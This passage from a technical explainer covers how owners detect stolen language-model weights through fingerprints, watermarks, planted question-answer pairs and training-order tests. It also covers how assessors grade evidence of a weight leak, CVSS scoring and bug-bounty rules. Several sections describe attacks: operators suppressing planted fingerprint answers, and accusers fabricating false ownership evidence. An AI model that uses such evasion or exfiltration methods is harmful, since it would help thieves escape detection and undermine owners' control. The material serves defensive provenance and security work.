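Two models can also match because they belong to the same family, even if neither contains the other's weights. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) identifies groups of units that become active together. Its fingerprint matches Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Matching across sizes is useful for detecting a stolen model that the thief has enlarged, but it makes theft harder to distinguish from a shared family.

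A dishonest accuser can also manipulate fingerprints that depend on input text, by searching for text that makes unrelated models look similar. The SELF paper demonstrated this on HuRef, an earlier fingerprint. After 100 rounds of searching, the similarity between Llama 2 and Qwen1.5-7B had risen from 28 to 95 percent, although neither model had changed.

With methods like TrFP, the owner has to keep the test texts secret so that thieves can't train against them, but the accused needs to know that the owner didn't pick the texts to produce a match. The owner could address both concerns by depositing a hash of the texts with a third party before the suspect model appears. SELF avoids the problem because it uses no input text.

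A similarity score also has to be compared with the scores between unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain features of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before someone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The group's analysis also went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

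Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a tool like theirs can make. Their tool reports a relationship between two models only when it estimates the probability of one to be at least 90 percent, and labels anything between 50 and 90 percent "suggestive, not conclusive". Even its strongest verdict is only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the other model. *DistDNA* (2026), which studies fingerprints based on models' answers, argues that similar answers alone can't support a claim of copied weights, and that the accused should have a way to contest a match.

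### What common descent leaves open

Zhu and colleagues' tests can establish that two models are not independent, but not how they are related. One may descend from the other, or both may descend from a third. This is a serious problem for an owner whose model started from an open one such as Llama 2, because thousands of other developers may have used the same starting point, and the tests would find their models related to the owner's without any theft.

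An owner who fine-tuned an open model can subtract the open model's weights from both their own model and the suspect model, then compare the differences. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so the differences should have little in common if the two models were fine-tuned independently. If they match closely, the suspect model probably contains the owner's work.

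Most similarity scores also give the same result whichever model comes first, so they can't show who copied whom. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose the models are points on a map, with one descendant a kilometre north of the parent and another a kilometre east. From the parent, the descendants lie 90 degrees apart. From the northern descendant, the parent is due south and the other descendant is south-east, only 45 degrees apart, so the wider angle identifies the parent.

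The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of decisions in a test on 176 models from 16 families. The test took its correct answers from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, some of which may be wrong. An owner could use one of its own unreleased versions as the third model. The method was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of pair) was 82.4 percent, which is too low for the result to support an accusation of theft by itself.

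Direct access to the weights helps show which of two models was derived from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that two earlier methods based on models' answers can't show this direction, while another earlier method, MoTHer, can but requires the weights.

Even when the owner knows which model was copied from the other, comparing the weights doesn't show exactly when the copying happened. An exact match with a checkpoint gives the earliest possible date, because nobody can have copied the checkpoint before the owner saved it. To date the copying more precisely, the owner needs storage logs or other records.

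Comparing weights also can't show whether the copying was authorised. Mistral did nothing wrong merely by building Miqu from Llama 2, because Meta had released Llama 2 for others to download and build on. Miqu was a leak because Mistral had given its weights only to early-access customers, and someone at one of them published the weights. Comparing Miqu with Llama 2 can't reveal that. Mistral could have compared the posted file with its own copy, using a hash if the leaker had not changed the file. But identical files have the same hash, so if several customers had received the same file, Mistral would have needed something else to identify the source, such as a different watermark for each customer.

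## Marks planted in advance and tests through a model's answers

If an owner makes each copy of a model slightly different before distributing it, they can later tell which copy leaked. The difference can be a watermark (a message hidden in the weights) or an unusual answer to a secret question. Secret questions also help when a thief keeps the files private and only offers the model through a website or app.

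### What a different mark in each copy adds

If every copy of a model carries the same mark, the mark can only show whose model leaked. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that this establishes an infringement but doesn't identify the customer responsible. Putting a different mark in each copy narrows the search to the people and programs that could read the leaked copy.

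Marks can also help a company work out which of its own systems a model was stolen from. Suppose the company in the earlier example marks the files in its bucket, and each inference server adds its own mark when it loads them. A recovered model with only the bucket's mark probably came from storage, so the company should check the bucket's read logs. If the model also has a server's mark, the company should check that server's network records from the time it started.

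The mark shows which copy was stolen, but not who stole it. If an employee and an intruder both had access to the same server, either could have taken files with the same mark. Marking also changes the files' hashes, so the owner has to keep a separate list of hashes for each marked copy.

### Writing a message into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records where and when a copy was made. It works in four steps:

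1. The owner writes a 128-bit message that gives the time and the data centre or server.
2. An error-correcting code adds check bits, which make it possible to repair the message if some bits change.
3. A program spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights in one layer by changing each weight very slightly.
4. To read the message, the owner measures the combined effect of these changes and uses the check bits to correct any errors.

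The size of each change is 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million chosen weights, each change would be only 0.6 percent of the standard deviation, too small for anyone to spot in a single weight. But an owner who knows the pattern can add up the changes across all the weights, while the weights' natural values largely cancel out.

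The researchers also designed the watermark to avoid the direction in which further training would probably push the weights. Once the weights and some sample data were loaded, calculating the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 chip, so a company could watermark a copy of the model every time a server starts.

After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and Brown and colleagues report that the code recovered the whole message. These figures don't quite fit the code they name, BCH(511,447). It has 511 bits, of which 64 are check bits, and can repair about seven errors. An error rate of 3 percent would produce

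511 × 0.03 ≈ 15 errors,

which is about twice as many as the code can repair. The figures fit better if the researchers shortened the code to the 128-bit message plus 64 check bits. Three percent of 192 bits is about six errors, but the paper doesn't mention shortening. Even then, random errors at a rate of 3 percent would exceed seven about one time in five. The true error rate was probably well below 3 percent, and an owner who wanted a safety margin could add more check bits.

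The fine-tuning was also light. Vicuna 1.5, the least altered descendant of Llama 2 in the previous section, had about 300 times as much further training. Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it or against the extreme compression they expect a thief to use.

*LineageMark* (2026) offers some evidence about compression, though for a different watermark. The researchers put four users' marks into one 1.3-billion-parameter model. All four marks survived storage at 8 bits per weight and five light forms of fine-tuning. At 4 bits, more than 90 percent of each mark was still readable. Deleting weights at random did more damage. A thief who compresses a model heavily to get it past a network limit could therefore damage the mark without knowing it was there.

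### Planted questions and answers

An owner who can only send questions to a suspect model can't read a watermark of this kind. To prepare for this case, the owner can fine-tune their own model in advance to give particular answers to a few secret questions. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answers.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) uses ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". The owner computes a cryptographic hash of each question together with the full lists of questions and answers, and that hash determines which answer to plant. Changing one question therefore changes all ten hashes. This makes it harder for a dishonest accuser to ask someone else's model a few questions, note the answers and later claim to have planted them.

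The owner claims a match if the suspect model gives at least two of the ten expected answers. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives any one of them by chance one time in 1,000. Ten questions form 45 pairs, so the chance of two matches is roughly

45 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000045.

The exact false-positive rate is 4.48 × 10^-5, or about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each expected answer 90 percent of the time would pass more than 99.99 percent of the time. The false-positive rate depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance that an unmarked model gives an expected answer, which comes from tests on a few unmarked models. If that chance were 1 in 256, the false-positive rate would be about 15 times higher, at 0.07 percent.

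An operator's standing instructions can change how a model begins its answers, so the researchers trained models to give the planted answers under many different instructions. They tested the method on four models with up to 13 billion parameters. Heavy fine-tuning weakened the fingerprints, but they survived in most cases.

#### Spreading the signal over many answers

An owner can also train a model to use certain words slightly more often, without planting any fixed answer. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" words and others, and the split changes with the preceding words. The owner trains the model to favour green words in one setting, such as when it writes in French. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 1,000 words from an unmarked model should contain about 250 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 14. A count of 320 would be about five standard deviations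 above that, which is very unlikely by chance.

This signal can make the model worse. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) lists harmlessness among five qualities that a fingerprint needs. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier scheme was far from harmless. The marked model's accuracy on French tests dropped only from 64 to 61 percent, but an AI judge's average score for its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73.

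Hwang and colleagues' version favours a green word only if its probability is already close to that of the model's most likely word. The signal in each answer is weaker, but the owner can combine many answers. In their tests, this produced better writing at the same level of detectability.

### When customers pool their copies

Customers with differently marked copies can ask both copies the same questions and look for answers that differ. If every planted question is unique to one copy, they can recognise and block all of them this way. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes giving each copy a random selection from a large pool of questions, so that several copies share some planted questions.

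Suppose the pool has 2,048 questions and each copy has a 24.3 percent chance of receiving any one of them, the probability used in the paper's tests. Three customers who pool their copies would have

2,048 × 0.243 × 0.243 × 0.243 ≈ 29

questions in common. All three copies give the same answer to these, so comparing the copies doesn't reveal them. When the owner asks all 2,048 questions, the shared ones still work. Each guilty customer's copy contains all 29, while an innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven by chance. In the paper's tests with groups of three, detection was nearly perfect once the pool had more than 2,048 questions.

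Liu, Shin and Wang apply a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which select among parts called experts. Each customer gets an identity of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, allowing about 4.3 billion identities. The owner trains 64 small sets of weight changes once, one for each value in each position, and adds the 16 that match a customer's identity to that customer's copy. A secret phrase for each position makes the model select a particular expert, which reveals the symbol in that position.

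An owner with the leaked files can see directly which experts the model uses, while one who can only query the model has to infer them from its answers. Across five models with up to 30 billion parameters, Liu, Shin and Wang report up to 100 percent accuracy with the files and at least 98.8 percent without them. They chose the identities so that an average of several customers' weights would still identify those customers. This protection only works for groups up to a certain size, which depends on the length of the code and the number of customers.

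### A test based on the order of the training data

An owner who planted nothing may still have usable evidence in the training records. Language models tend to recall text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this trace to test whether a suspect model comes from the owner's training run. The test has four steps:

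1. Take a random sample of the training texts and look up when the owner's model saw each one.
2. Measure how probable each text is according to the suspect model.
3. Calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the training order.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value.

The test works only if the owner shuffled the training data at random, as developers commonly do. An unrelated model's recall of the texts should then not follow that order, even if its developer used exactly the same texts. The order doesn't have to be secret.

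The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 texts would give a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to count as evidence, while a million would give about 10^-23. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and the owner can correct for this by subtracting the results of a model known to be unrelated. This reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold.

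#### Results on fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 in all but six cases. Four of the six were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, the smallest Pythia size in that test. In three of those four, the fine-tuning that hid the model's origin also made it much worse at predicting text.

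The trace was also still detectable in one OLMo model after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10^-10, although the test required 64 million tokens of queries. Public documentation describing a popular Pythia model as trained on data without duplicates appears to be wrong, because the test matched the model to the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

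Many commercial services return only text, not probabilities. The researchers estimated the probabilities from the text and still obtained low p-values. They also tried to identify a model using only text it had already written, by comparing how well the original model and versions trained on reshuffled data predicted that text. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. This method also requires repeating the last part of training, which would be expensive for a leading model.

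#### What the training order can't show

The test shows that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run. Unlike most similarity scores, it also shows which model was derived from the other, because the owner's random shuffle of the training data can't have come from the suspect. But it doesn't identify which copy leaked, since every copy has the same training history.

A match between a suspect model and the owner's training order may not prove that anyone copied the weights. The owner's model leaves faint traces of that order in the text it generates, so a model distilled from enough of that text could in principle inherit them. Another developer who trained on the same data in the same published order could also produce a match. This is a realistic concern for open models such as Pythia, but less so for a company that keeps its training order private.

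The owner needs detailed training records and may not want to show them to a court or a competitor. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the training data's order, such as the positions of the Wikipedia articles.

### Fingerprints against a hostile operator

Most tests of planted fingerprints involve ordinary changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. But a thief who runs the model controls every answer the owner receives. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against an attacker with this control, who knew how each scheme worked but not the owner's secrets. The attacks made every fingerprint question fail for eight schemes, including Russinovich and colleagues' method, 94 percent fail for another, and 65 percent fail for the last. They usually caused little loss of quality for ordinary users.

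The percentages depend on how the owner checks the answers. When Nasery and colleagues accepted the expected answer anywhere in the reply, the attack on Russinovich and colleagues' method stopped about 95 percent of the questions from working. An owner who had planted 128 questions could still expect about six to work. But this looser check also produces more accidental matches, so two matches would no longer be enough evidence.

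The scheme that held up best spreads its signal over many answers, and an owner could partly offset the attack by asking more questions. The weaker schemes often relied on unnatural-looking questions or on fixed answers that the model gave with unusual confidence. Nasery and colleagues recommend questions that resemble ordinary ones and checks that don't require an exact answer. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that an operator who runs several models together can also suppress planted answers.

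A failed fingerprint check is therefore no evidence that a model doesn't come from stolen weights, but these attacks don't make a successful check less convincing. Nasery and colleagues tested only chat models with up to about 8 billion parameters and did not attack methods that read the weights. The training-order test was published a month later and was not among the ten schemes.

### False claims by owners

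An accuser can also fabricate evidence of theft. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in image-recognition models, which can misidentify a picture after a very slight alteration. An altered picture that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. A dishonest owner can therefore register such pictures as a fingerprint, then accuse a competitor whose model makes the same mistakes.

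The researchers registered 100 pictures for each false claim and tested them on models that nobody had copied. When the judge used a moderate threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six ownership tests the researchers tried. One target was Amazon's Rekognition service, whose inner workings they couldn't see. In one test, Rekognition's answers matched 68.4 percent of the registered ones, and a claim needed only 42.4 percent to succeed. The strictest threshold stopped false claims against only one of the six tests. *FIT-Print* (2025) also found existing fingerprinting methods vulnerable to false claims.

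These results don't show how easy the same trick would be with a language model. Using a hash to determine the answers should make it harder, because the accuser can't choose to register mistakes that many models share. But an accuser who has already seen the suspect model's answers could keep trying new sets of questions until two answers matched by chance. At Russinovich and colleagues' false-positive rate, this would take about 22,000 sets on average.

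The training-order test has a similar weakness. A dishonest accuser could measure which texts the suspect model recalls best and then invent a training order to match. The test would then produce an extremely small p-value that is not evidence of theft.

### Commitments, originals and outside judges

An owner can answer some of these objections by depositing a dated hash before any dispute, as suggested earlier for secret test texts. The hash should cover the model, the questions, the expected answers and the training order. This prevents an accuser from inventing questions or a training order after seeing the suspect model, and a thief who adds a new mark to a stolen model can't produce a commitment as early as the owner's.

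Liu, Zhang and colleagues assumed dated commitments in all their experiments, and false claims still succeeded because the accuser had registered pictures likely to fool models that did not yet exist. A judge therefore needs to check how the accuser produced the evidence, and could also test the registered pictures on several unrelated models. If those models also give the matching answers, the match is not evidence of theft.

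*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another way to settle a dispute between two people who have each marked the same model. The real owner can produce a version with no marks and one with only their own mark. The thief started from a marked copy, so the thief's supposed original still contains the owner's mark. This helps only if the owner has kept the unmarked version safe and the thief can't remove the mark. It doesn't protect an innocent developer who never had a copy.

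Russinovich and colleagues propose settling ownership disputes by checking who can show a fingerprint in the earliest public version of the model. This works for openly released models, but if a private model is stolen, the thief's release may be the earliest public version, so the owner would need a dated commitment instead.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts outside parties in control of the test. A registration authority chooses a secret key and some texts in advance. The key sets up a program that scrambles the texts, and the owner trains the model to restore them. In a dispute, a judge sends a scrambled text to the suspect service and checks whether the answer is close enough to the original. The judge uses a new text each time, so a thief who learns one can't prepare the model for the next case.

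Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 models they tested, despite more than ten kinds of attack. Those are the designers' own tests, and Nasery and colleagues did not include iSeal among their ten schemes. An operator may also recognise the scrambled text because it looks unusual. The method relies partly on trust, since it assumes that the authority and the judge are both honest.

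| Method | Access needed | Preparation needed | What a positive result proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | The suspect model's files | Mark each copy and keep the key | The model came from a particular marked copy | Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal |
| Planted questions and answers | Answers to a few questions | Fine-tune the model and register the questions | The model came from a marked version, or a particular copy if each has its own questions | The operator can suppress the answers |
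| Word preferences spread over many answers | Many answers | Fine-tune the model and keep the key | The model very probably carries the owner's signal | A strong signal harms quality, and a weak one requires more queries |
| Customer codes for mixture-of-experts models | The files, or many answers | Train the weight changes once and give each customer a different set | Which customer's copy leaked | A large enough group of customers can defeat the code |
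| Training-order test | Many answers, preferably with probabilities | Shuffle the training data and keep a dated record of the order | The model depends on the owner's training run | It can't identify the leaked copy and may not rule out distillation |

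## What each level of evidence proves about impact

Recognising a stolen model only helps once someone has found a suspect copy. A security assessor usually starts work earlier, when a flaw has made theft possible but nobody knows whether anyone has exploited it. In a security report, impact means what a flaw lets an attacker do, whether or not anyone has done it. An assessor can therefore prove serious impact without causing the harm, and has to decide how much evidence is enough.

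### Eight levels of evidence

The table uses the 2 TB model from the earlier examples, stored as 400 files of 5 GB each, called shards. The model's owner has asked an assessor to test what the contractor's forgotten access key can do.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open | Risk from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A permission exists | A rule appears to let the key read the files | Whether something else blocks the read | Very little |
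| 2. The key can list files | Outsiders can see names, sizes and dates | Whether they can read any contents | Names may reveal unreleased models |
| 3. The key can read one file's description | The file exists, and the service will give details about it | Whether the service will decrypt and send the contents | Little, unless the description holds internal notes |
| 4. The key can read a few bytes | That file's contents are readable now | Whether the other files are readable, and whether any are real weights | A false alarm, and a trace of confidential data on the assessor's machine |
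| 5. The key can read a whole file | The service will send 5 GB without stopping | The other 399 files | The assessor now has to protect a piece of the model |
| 6. A usable copy has left | No limit or alarm stopped the transfer in time | Whether anyone can or will run the copy | The assessor holds the whole model and could lose it |
| 7. The copy runs | The copy is complete enough to use | Whether anyone has suffered a loss | Further copies on the machines that run it |
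| 8. Someone suffers harm | A real loss | Whether this copy caused it | The assessor would have to cause the harm |

An assessor may reach a higher level without passing through the lower ones. Someone with a presigned URL can read a file without being able to list the bucket, so a failed attempt to list the files is poor evidence that they are safe. A monitoring program may also be able to list a bucket without being able to read anything in it.

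Listing files is already a minor disclosure. Microsoft's *Security bug bar sample*, a template for rating flaws, includes revealing a file's existence among its examples of information disclosure. The sizes of the 400 files would also let a stranger estimate how many parameters the model has. But a list contains no weights, so reporting it as "we accessed the model" would be misleading.

On S3, the same permission covers reading a file's metadata and reading its contents, so a successful metadata request is better evidence than a file listing. But S3 normally doesn't have to decrypt the file to answer that request, so it can succeed for someone without permission to use the master key, who couldn't read the contents.

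Reading a few bytes closes that gap, because S3 must decrypt the data before sending it. The bytes can also show whether the owner encrypted the file separately before uploading it. In the Safetensors format, the first eight bytes give the length of the file's table of contents, and the ninth is always an opening brace. If an assessor finds a plausible length followed by a brace, the file is almost certainly readable, and the assessor hasn't seen any weights. The table of contents lists the model's layers and their sizes, which the owner may also want to keep secret.

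Reading a whole file adds little beyond showing that no limit stops a 5 GB download. Taking all 400 files shows whether the owner would have noticed in time, which is more important. The owner can test this more safely with a dummy model made of 400 files of random numbers, with the same sizes, rules and encryption key as the real ones. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that invite outside testers, similarly recommends a test environment filled with dummy data.

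An assessor almost never needs to run a copied model, because the owner already knows that the original works. Comparing 400 hashes takes less work and is a more reliable way to check whether the copy is complete. Running the copy matters more after a real theft of files whose contents are uncertain, such as the "incomplete model weights" from Fireworks AI.

Evidence of harm, such as a public posting of the files or a competitor's product, has to come from outside the storage system. The owner also has to show that the harm came from the copied weights. A competitor's similar model might have been distilled from the original model's outputs, in which case securing the storage bucket would not have prevented it.

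### From one small read to all 400 files

When a program requests a file, the storage service checks the program's identity, the operation, the file's name and any special conditions, but not the value of the contents. If a single rule lets the contractor's key read everything in a folder, the service should treat a request for file 400 the same as a request for file 1.

An assessor who has both the text of the rule and one successful read has strong evidence about all 400 files. The text shows which files the rule covers, and the read shows that the rule works in practice. Either one alone is weaker evidence because another rule may override this one, and a single readable file may be an exception.

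Outside testers often can't see the access rules. If 40 of 400 files are blocked, a tester who picks one at random has a 90 percent chance of picking a readable one and could wrongly conclude that all 400 are readable. The tester would have to try 28 random files to bring the chance of missing every blocked one below 5 percent. It is easier to report the first successful read and let the owner look up the rules for the other files.

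Even when the rule is known, the inference can fail. The owner may have encrypted some files under a different master key that the contractor's identity has no permission to use. This can happen on AWS, but not in Google Cloud's standard arrangement, where readers need no permission on the key. The owner may also have restricted particular files, for example by denying access to anything labelled "unreleased".

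Even when every file is readable, a limit on size or speed may stop a thief from taking them all. An automatic rule might disable the key after the first 90 files, as in the earlier example. One small read then proves that each file is exposed, but not that a thief could steal the whole set. A link that expires in ten minutes raises the same doubt.

A file may also be a decoy filled with random numbers, which can still have a normal table of contents, or a real checkpoint from an early stage of training that the owner abandoned. The assessor can't rule out either possibility from a few bytes, but the owner can check the file's name, date and stored hash against its own records without anyone downloading more.

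### Whether readable weights are already lost

Security teams can agree on these facts and still disagree about the impact. Under what could be called the access view, confidentiality is completely lost as soon as an outsider can read the weights. A thief may need less than half an hour to copy them, the owner can't recall a copy, and many owners have no log that could show whether anyone made one. RAND calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" and warns that a thief would be almost completely free to abuse them.

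The opposing view is that impact requires a complete, current and usable copy. A partial copy normally doesn't run, and an old version may be worth little. Even a full copy is of limited use to someone without the hardware to run it. People who take this view also worry that if every readable file counts as a catastrophe, an owner with 50 findings can't tell which one to fix first.

If the flaw exposes only one of the model's 400 shards, the usable-copy view is mostly right. The thief gets 0.25 percent of the model, which might help them work out its design or compare it with other models but isn't enough to run it. The owner has still lost control of some confidential data, as the access view holds.

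If the flaw exposes all 400 files and the assessor chose to read only one, the usable-copy view understates the impact, because a thief with the same key would have no reason to stop at one file.

The impact of stealing an encrypted file depends on who can decrypt it. Encryption at rest doesn't stop someone with permission to read the file, but if the owner encrypted it before uploading and kept the key elsewhere, an outsider gets only scrambled data. The access view then overstates the loss, and its main argument, that nobody can recall a copy, becomes much weaker. As long as the thief doesn't have the key, the owner can make the stolen copy useless by destroying every copy of the key. The owner would lose the file too, unless another copy of the weights existed.

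Reading the weights of a model that anyone can already download, such as Kimi K3, reveals nothing secret, which makes such models the clearest case against the access view. Microsoft gives the theft of public weights its lowest severity rating, and 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the price list of a bug bounty programme run by Mozilla, excludes weight disclosure for the openly released model BLOOM. A flaw that exposes public weights may still expose private data, as the Microsoft storage link of 2023 did. A company's fine-tuned version of a public model may be secret.

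Proof of access is the more useful standard for rating a flaw, provided that the files are real, secret and readable in decrypted form. An owner who requires proof of a usable copy can't confirm the flaw's impact until someone has stolen the model. That stricter standard is better for describing what the owner has lost. For example, if a bucket has been open for a year without read logs, the owner should plan for the possibility that someone has the model, but has no basis for announcing that someone stole it.

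### How CVSS scores a readable bucket

Many security reports include a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the incident response association FIRST maintains. Version 3.1 scores run from 0 to 10. Tripwire's *Understanding Microsoft's CVSS v3.1 Ratings and Severity Scores* lists the bands as low (up to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above).

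CVSS rates confidentiality impact as none, low or high. High means that an attacker could obtain everything in the affected system, or a smaller amount of information whose disclosure would be directly and seriously damaging. Low means that the loss is limited or the attacker can't control what they get. Both ratings describe what a successful attack would allow, so the score is the same whether the assessor reads nine bytes or 2 TB.

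To score the contractor's key, the assessor makes these choices:

- The attack works over a network (0.85) and is not complicated (0.77).
- The attacker needs an ordinary account (0.62), and nobody else has to do anything (0.85).
- The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56).
- The key can't change or delete files, and the damage stays within the storage system.

CVSS assigns the numbers in brackets and combines them as follows:

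impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The sum is 6.430. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 6.5, which is medium severity. A real flaw in Azure Machine Learning has the same score. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2025-47995*, an attacker who already had some access could easily gain more, with a high impact on confidentiality.

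| Situation | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's key can read the whole model | 6.5 | Medium |
| Anyone on the internet can read the whole model | 7.5 | High |
| The key works only under unusual conditions that the attacker can't control | 5.3 | Medium |
| The key can read one shard, and the assessor rates the loss as low | 4.3 | Medium |
| The key can read the whole model, and the owner marks confidentiality as especially important | 8.3 | High |

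A medium score may seem too low for the loss of an entire model. The basic score doesn't reflect what the files are worth, so a model that cost $78 million to train gets the same 6.5 as a folder of confidential invoices. It also doesn't reflect that the owner can't undo the loss. The last row uses an optional part of CVSS that lets an owner give confidentiality more weight, which raises the impact figure by half. A report on exposed weights should probably include both scores and explain the difference.

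Microsoft's ratings take the value of the data into account. For online services, Microsoft bases severity on the data an attacker could reach and how easy the attack is. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) treats the theft of weights through a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure. It has a separate category for working out the weights from a model's answers, which Microsoft rates as critical if the weights are confidential, important if they are for general business use and low if they are public.

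### Bug bounty rules that reward proof and limit it

Bug bounty rules have to define which findings earn money and when testers must stop, and for model weights these two requirements can conflict.

#### Criteria that describe a completed theft

In 2023, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. They covered attacks that extract the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, but not inexact extraction or attacks on models that weren't confidential. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained these criteria in March 2025, and also required testers to target only their own accounts and never try to access anyone else's data.

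Taken literally, the two requirements conflict, because nobody can extract the exact weights of Google's confidential models without taking Google's data. Google probably wrote "exact" to exclude imitations built from a model's answers, and the criterion may describe what an attack could achieve rather than what a tester has to do. But a tester hoping to be paid could easily conclude that they needed to take the files.

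0DIN's criteria raise the same problem. It pays $15,000 for "extracting or deducing" a model's parameters and architectural details. 0DIN's *Weights and Layers Disclosure* gives the example of a researcher who breaks into the machines that serve a model, retrieves the weights and builds a near-identical replica, which is level 7 in the table above. The models on 0DIN's list belong to other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a tester would also need the owner's permission, and following the example without it would be theft.

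#### Where testers have to stop

Microsoft prohibits any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept. Its rules, as of July 2026, list extracting model weights as an example of forbidden data access. Testers also may not use other people's credentials, even publicly leaked ones, or interact with storage accounts they don't own. Anyone who comes across private data by accident has to stop, tell Microsoft, delete the data and mention it in the report.

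Under these rules, an outside tester who finds a leaked link to one of Microsoft's own storage accounts can report the link but not try it, which limits their evidence to level 1. Wiz's 2023 investigation would probably break the rules, because Wiz opened some of the exposed files. Testers have more freedom with flaws in the cloud platform itself, because Microsoft encourages them to create two accounts of their own and try to get from one to the other.

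Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 allows testers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and they must not download or keep any data. Yet Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept and may reject theoretical reports from AI tools or automated scanners. A tester who finds a readable bucket would have to prove the flaw without deliberately reading any part of someone else's file. The safest course would be to describe the permission that makes the bucket readable and ask Anthropic for a harmless file to read, since the policy invites testers to send questions.

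The July 2024 version of OpenAI's rules barred testers from accessing confidential company data. If a flaw exposed such data, they had to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. In very limited cases, OpenAI also offered to reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights. Testers could submit papers outside the normal bounty process.

#### What the money encourages

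| Programme | Reward that might apply | Conflict with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 AI criteria | Up to $13,337 | Strong if read literally |
| 0DIN | $15,000 | Strong, because the example involves taking the weights |
| Anthropic | No separate amount for weights | Moderate, because testers need working proof but can't take data |
| Microsoft Copilot | Up to $12,000 for information disclosure | Moderate, because an incomplete report earns a tenth as much |
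| Google Cloud | Up to $25,000 for gaining read-only access | Weak, because Google considers the worst possible outcome |
| OpenAI | Up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings | Weak, because no criterion requires taking data |

The Microsoft figures come from the company's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026. A critical information disclosure earns $12,000 with a complete report and $1,200 without one. According to Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a report without a working exploit may earn only part of the bounty. A tester who breaks the testing rules can lose the whole bounty, which should discourage most people from taking more data to strengthen a report. Microsoft also lets testers report a flaw first and send a working exploit within 90 days for a possible extra payment, so they have less reason to keep testing before they report.

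In a March 2025 version of its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google says it judges a flaw by the impact the report demonstrates, not by its potential impact. But it tells testers who ask how to show severity without snooping to report immediately, and promises to consider the maximum impact when it sets the reward. It says it routinely pays more for good reports whose writers missed how serious the flaw was. This is the clearest promise in any of these programmes that testers won't lose money by stopping early.

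In October 2025, Google replaced its 2023 arrangement for AI products with a dedicated AI bug bounty programme (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The programme still covers model theft, but interaction with an AI system must be an integral part of the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A report of an open storage bucket would therefore probably belong in one of Google's other programmes.

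OpenAI raised its top bug bounty reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. In 2026 it added a separate bounty for AI safety problems. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the new program accepts findings about exposed proprietary information and pays up to $7,500.

Bug bounty amounts are not a good guide to the impact of losing a model. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* puts Google's reward for reporting model theft at no more than $5,000, compared with $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. Bounties reflect what a company wants outsiders to look for and what it has to pay to get their help, so a $5,000 bounty is not evidence that stolen weights are a minor problem.

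## How to document minimal proof in a security report

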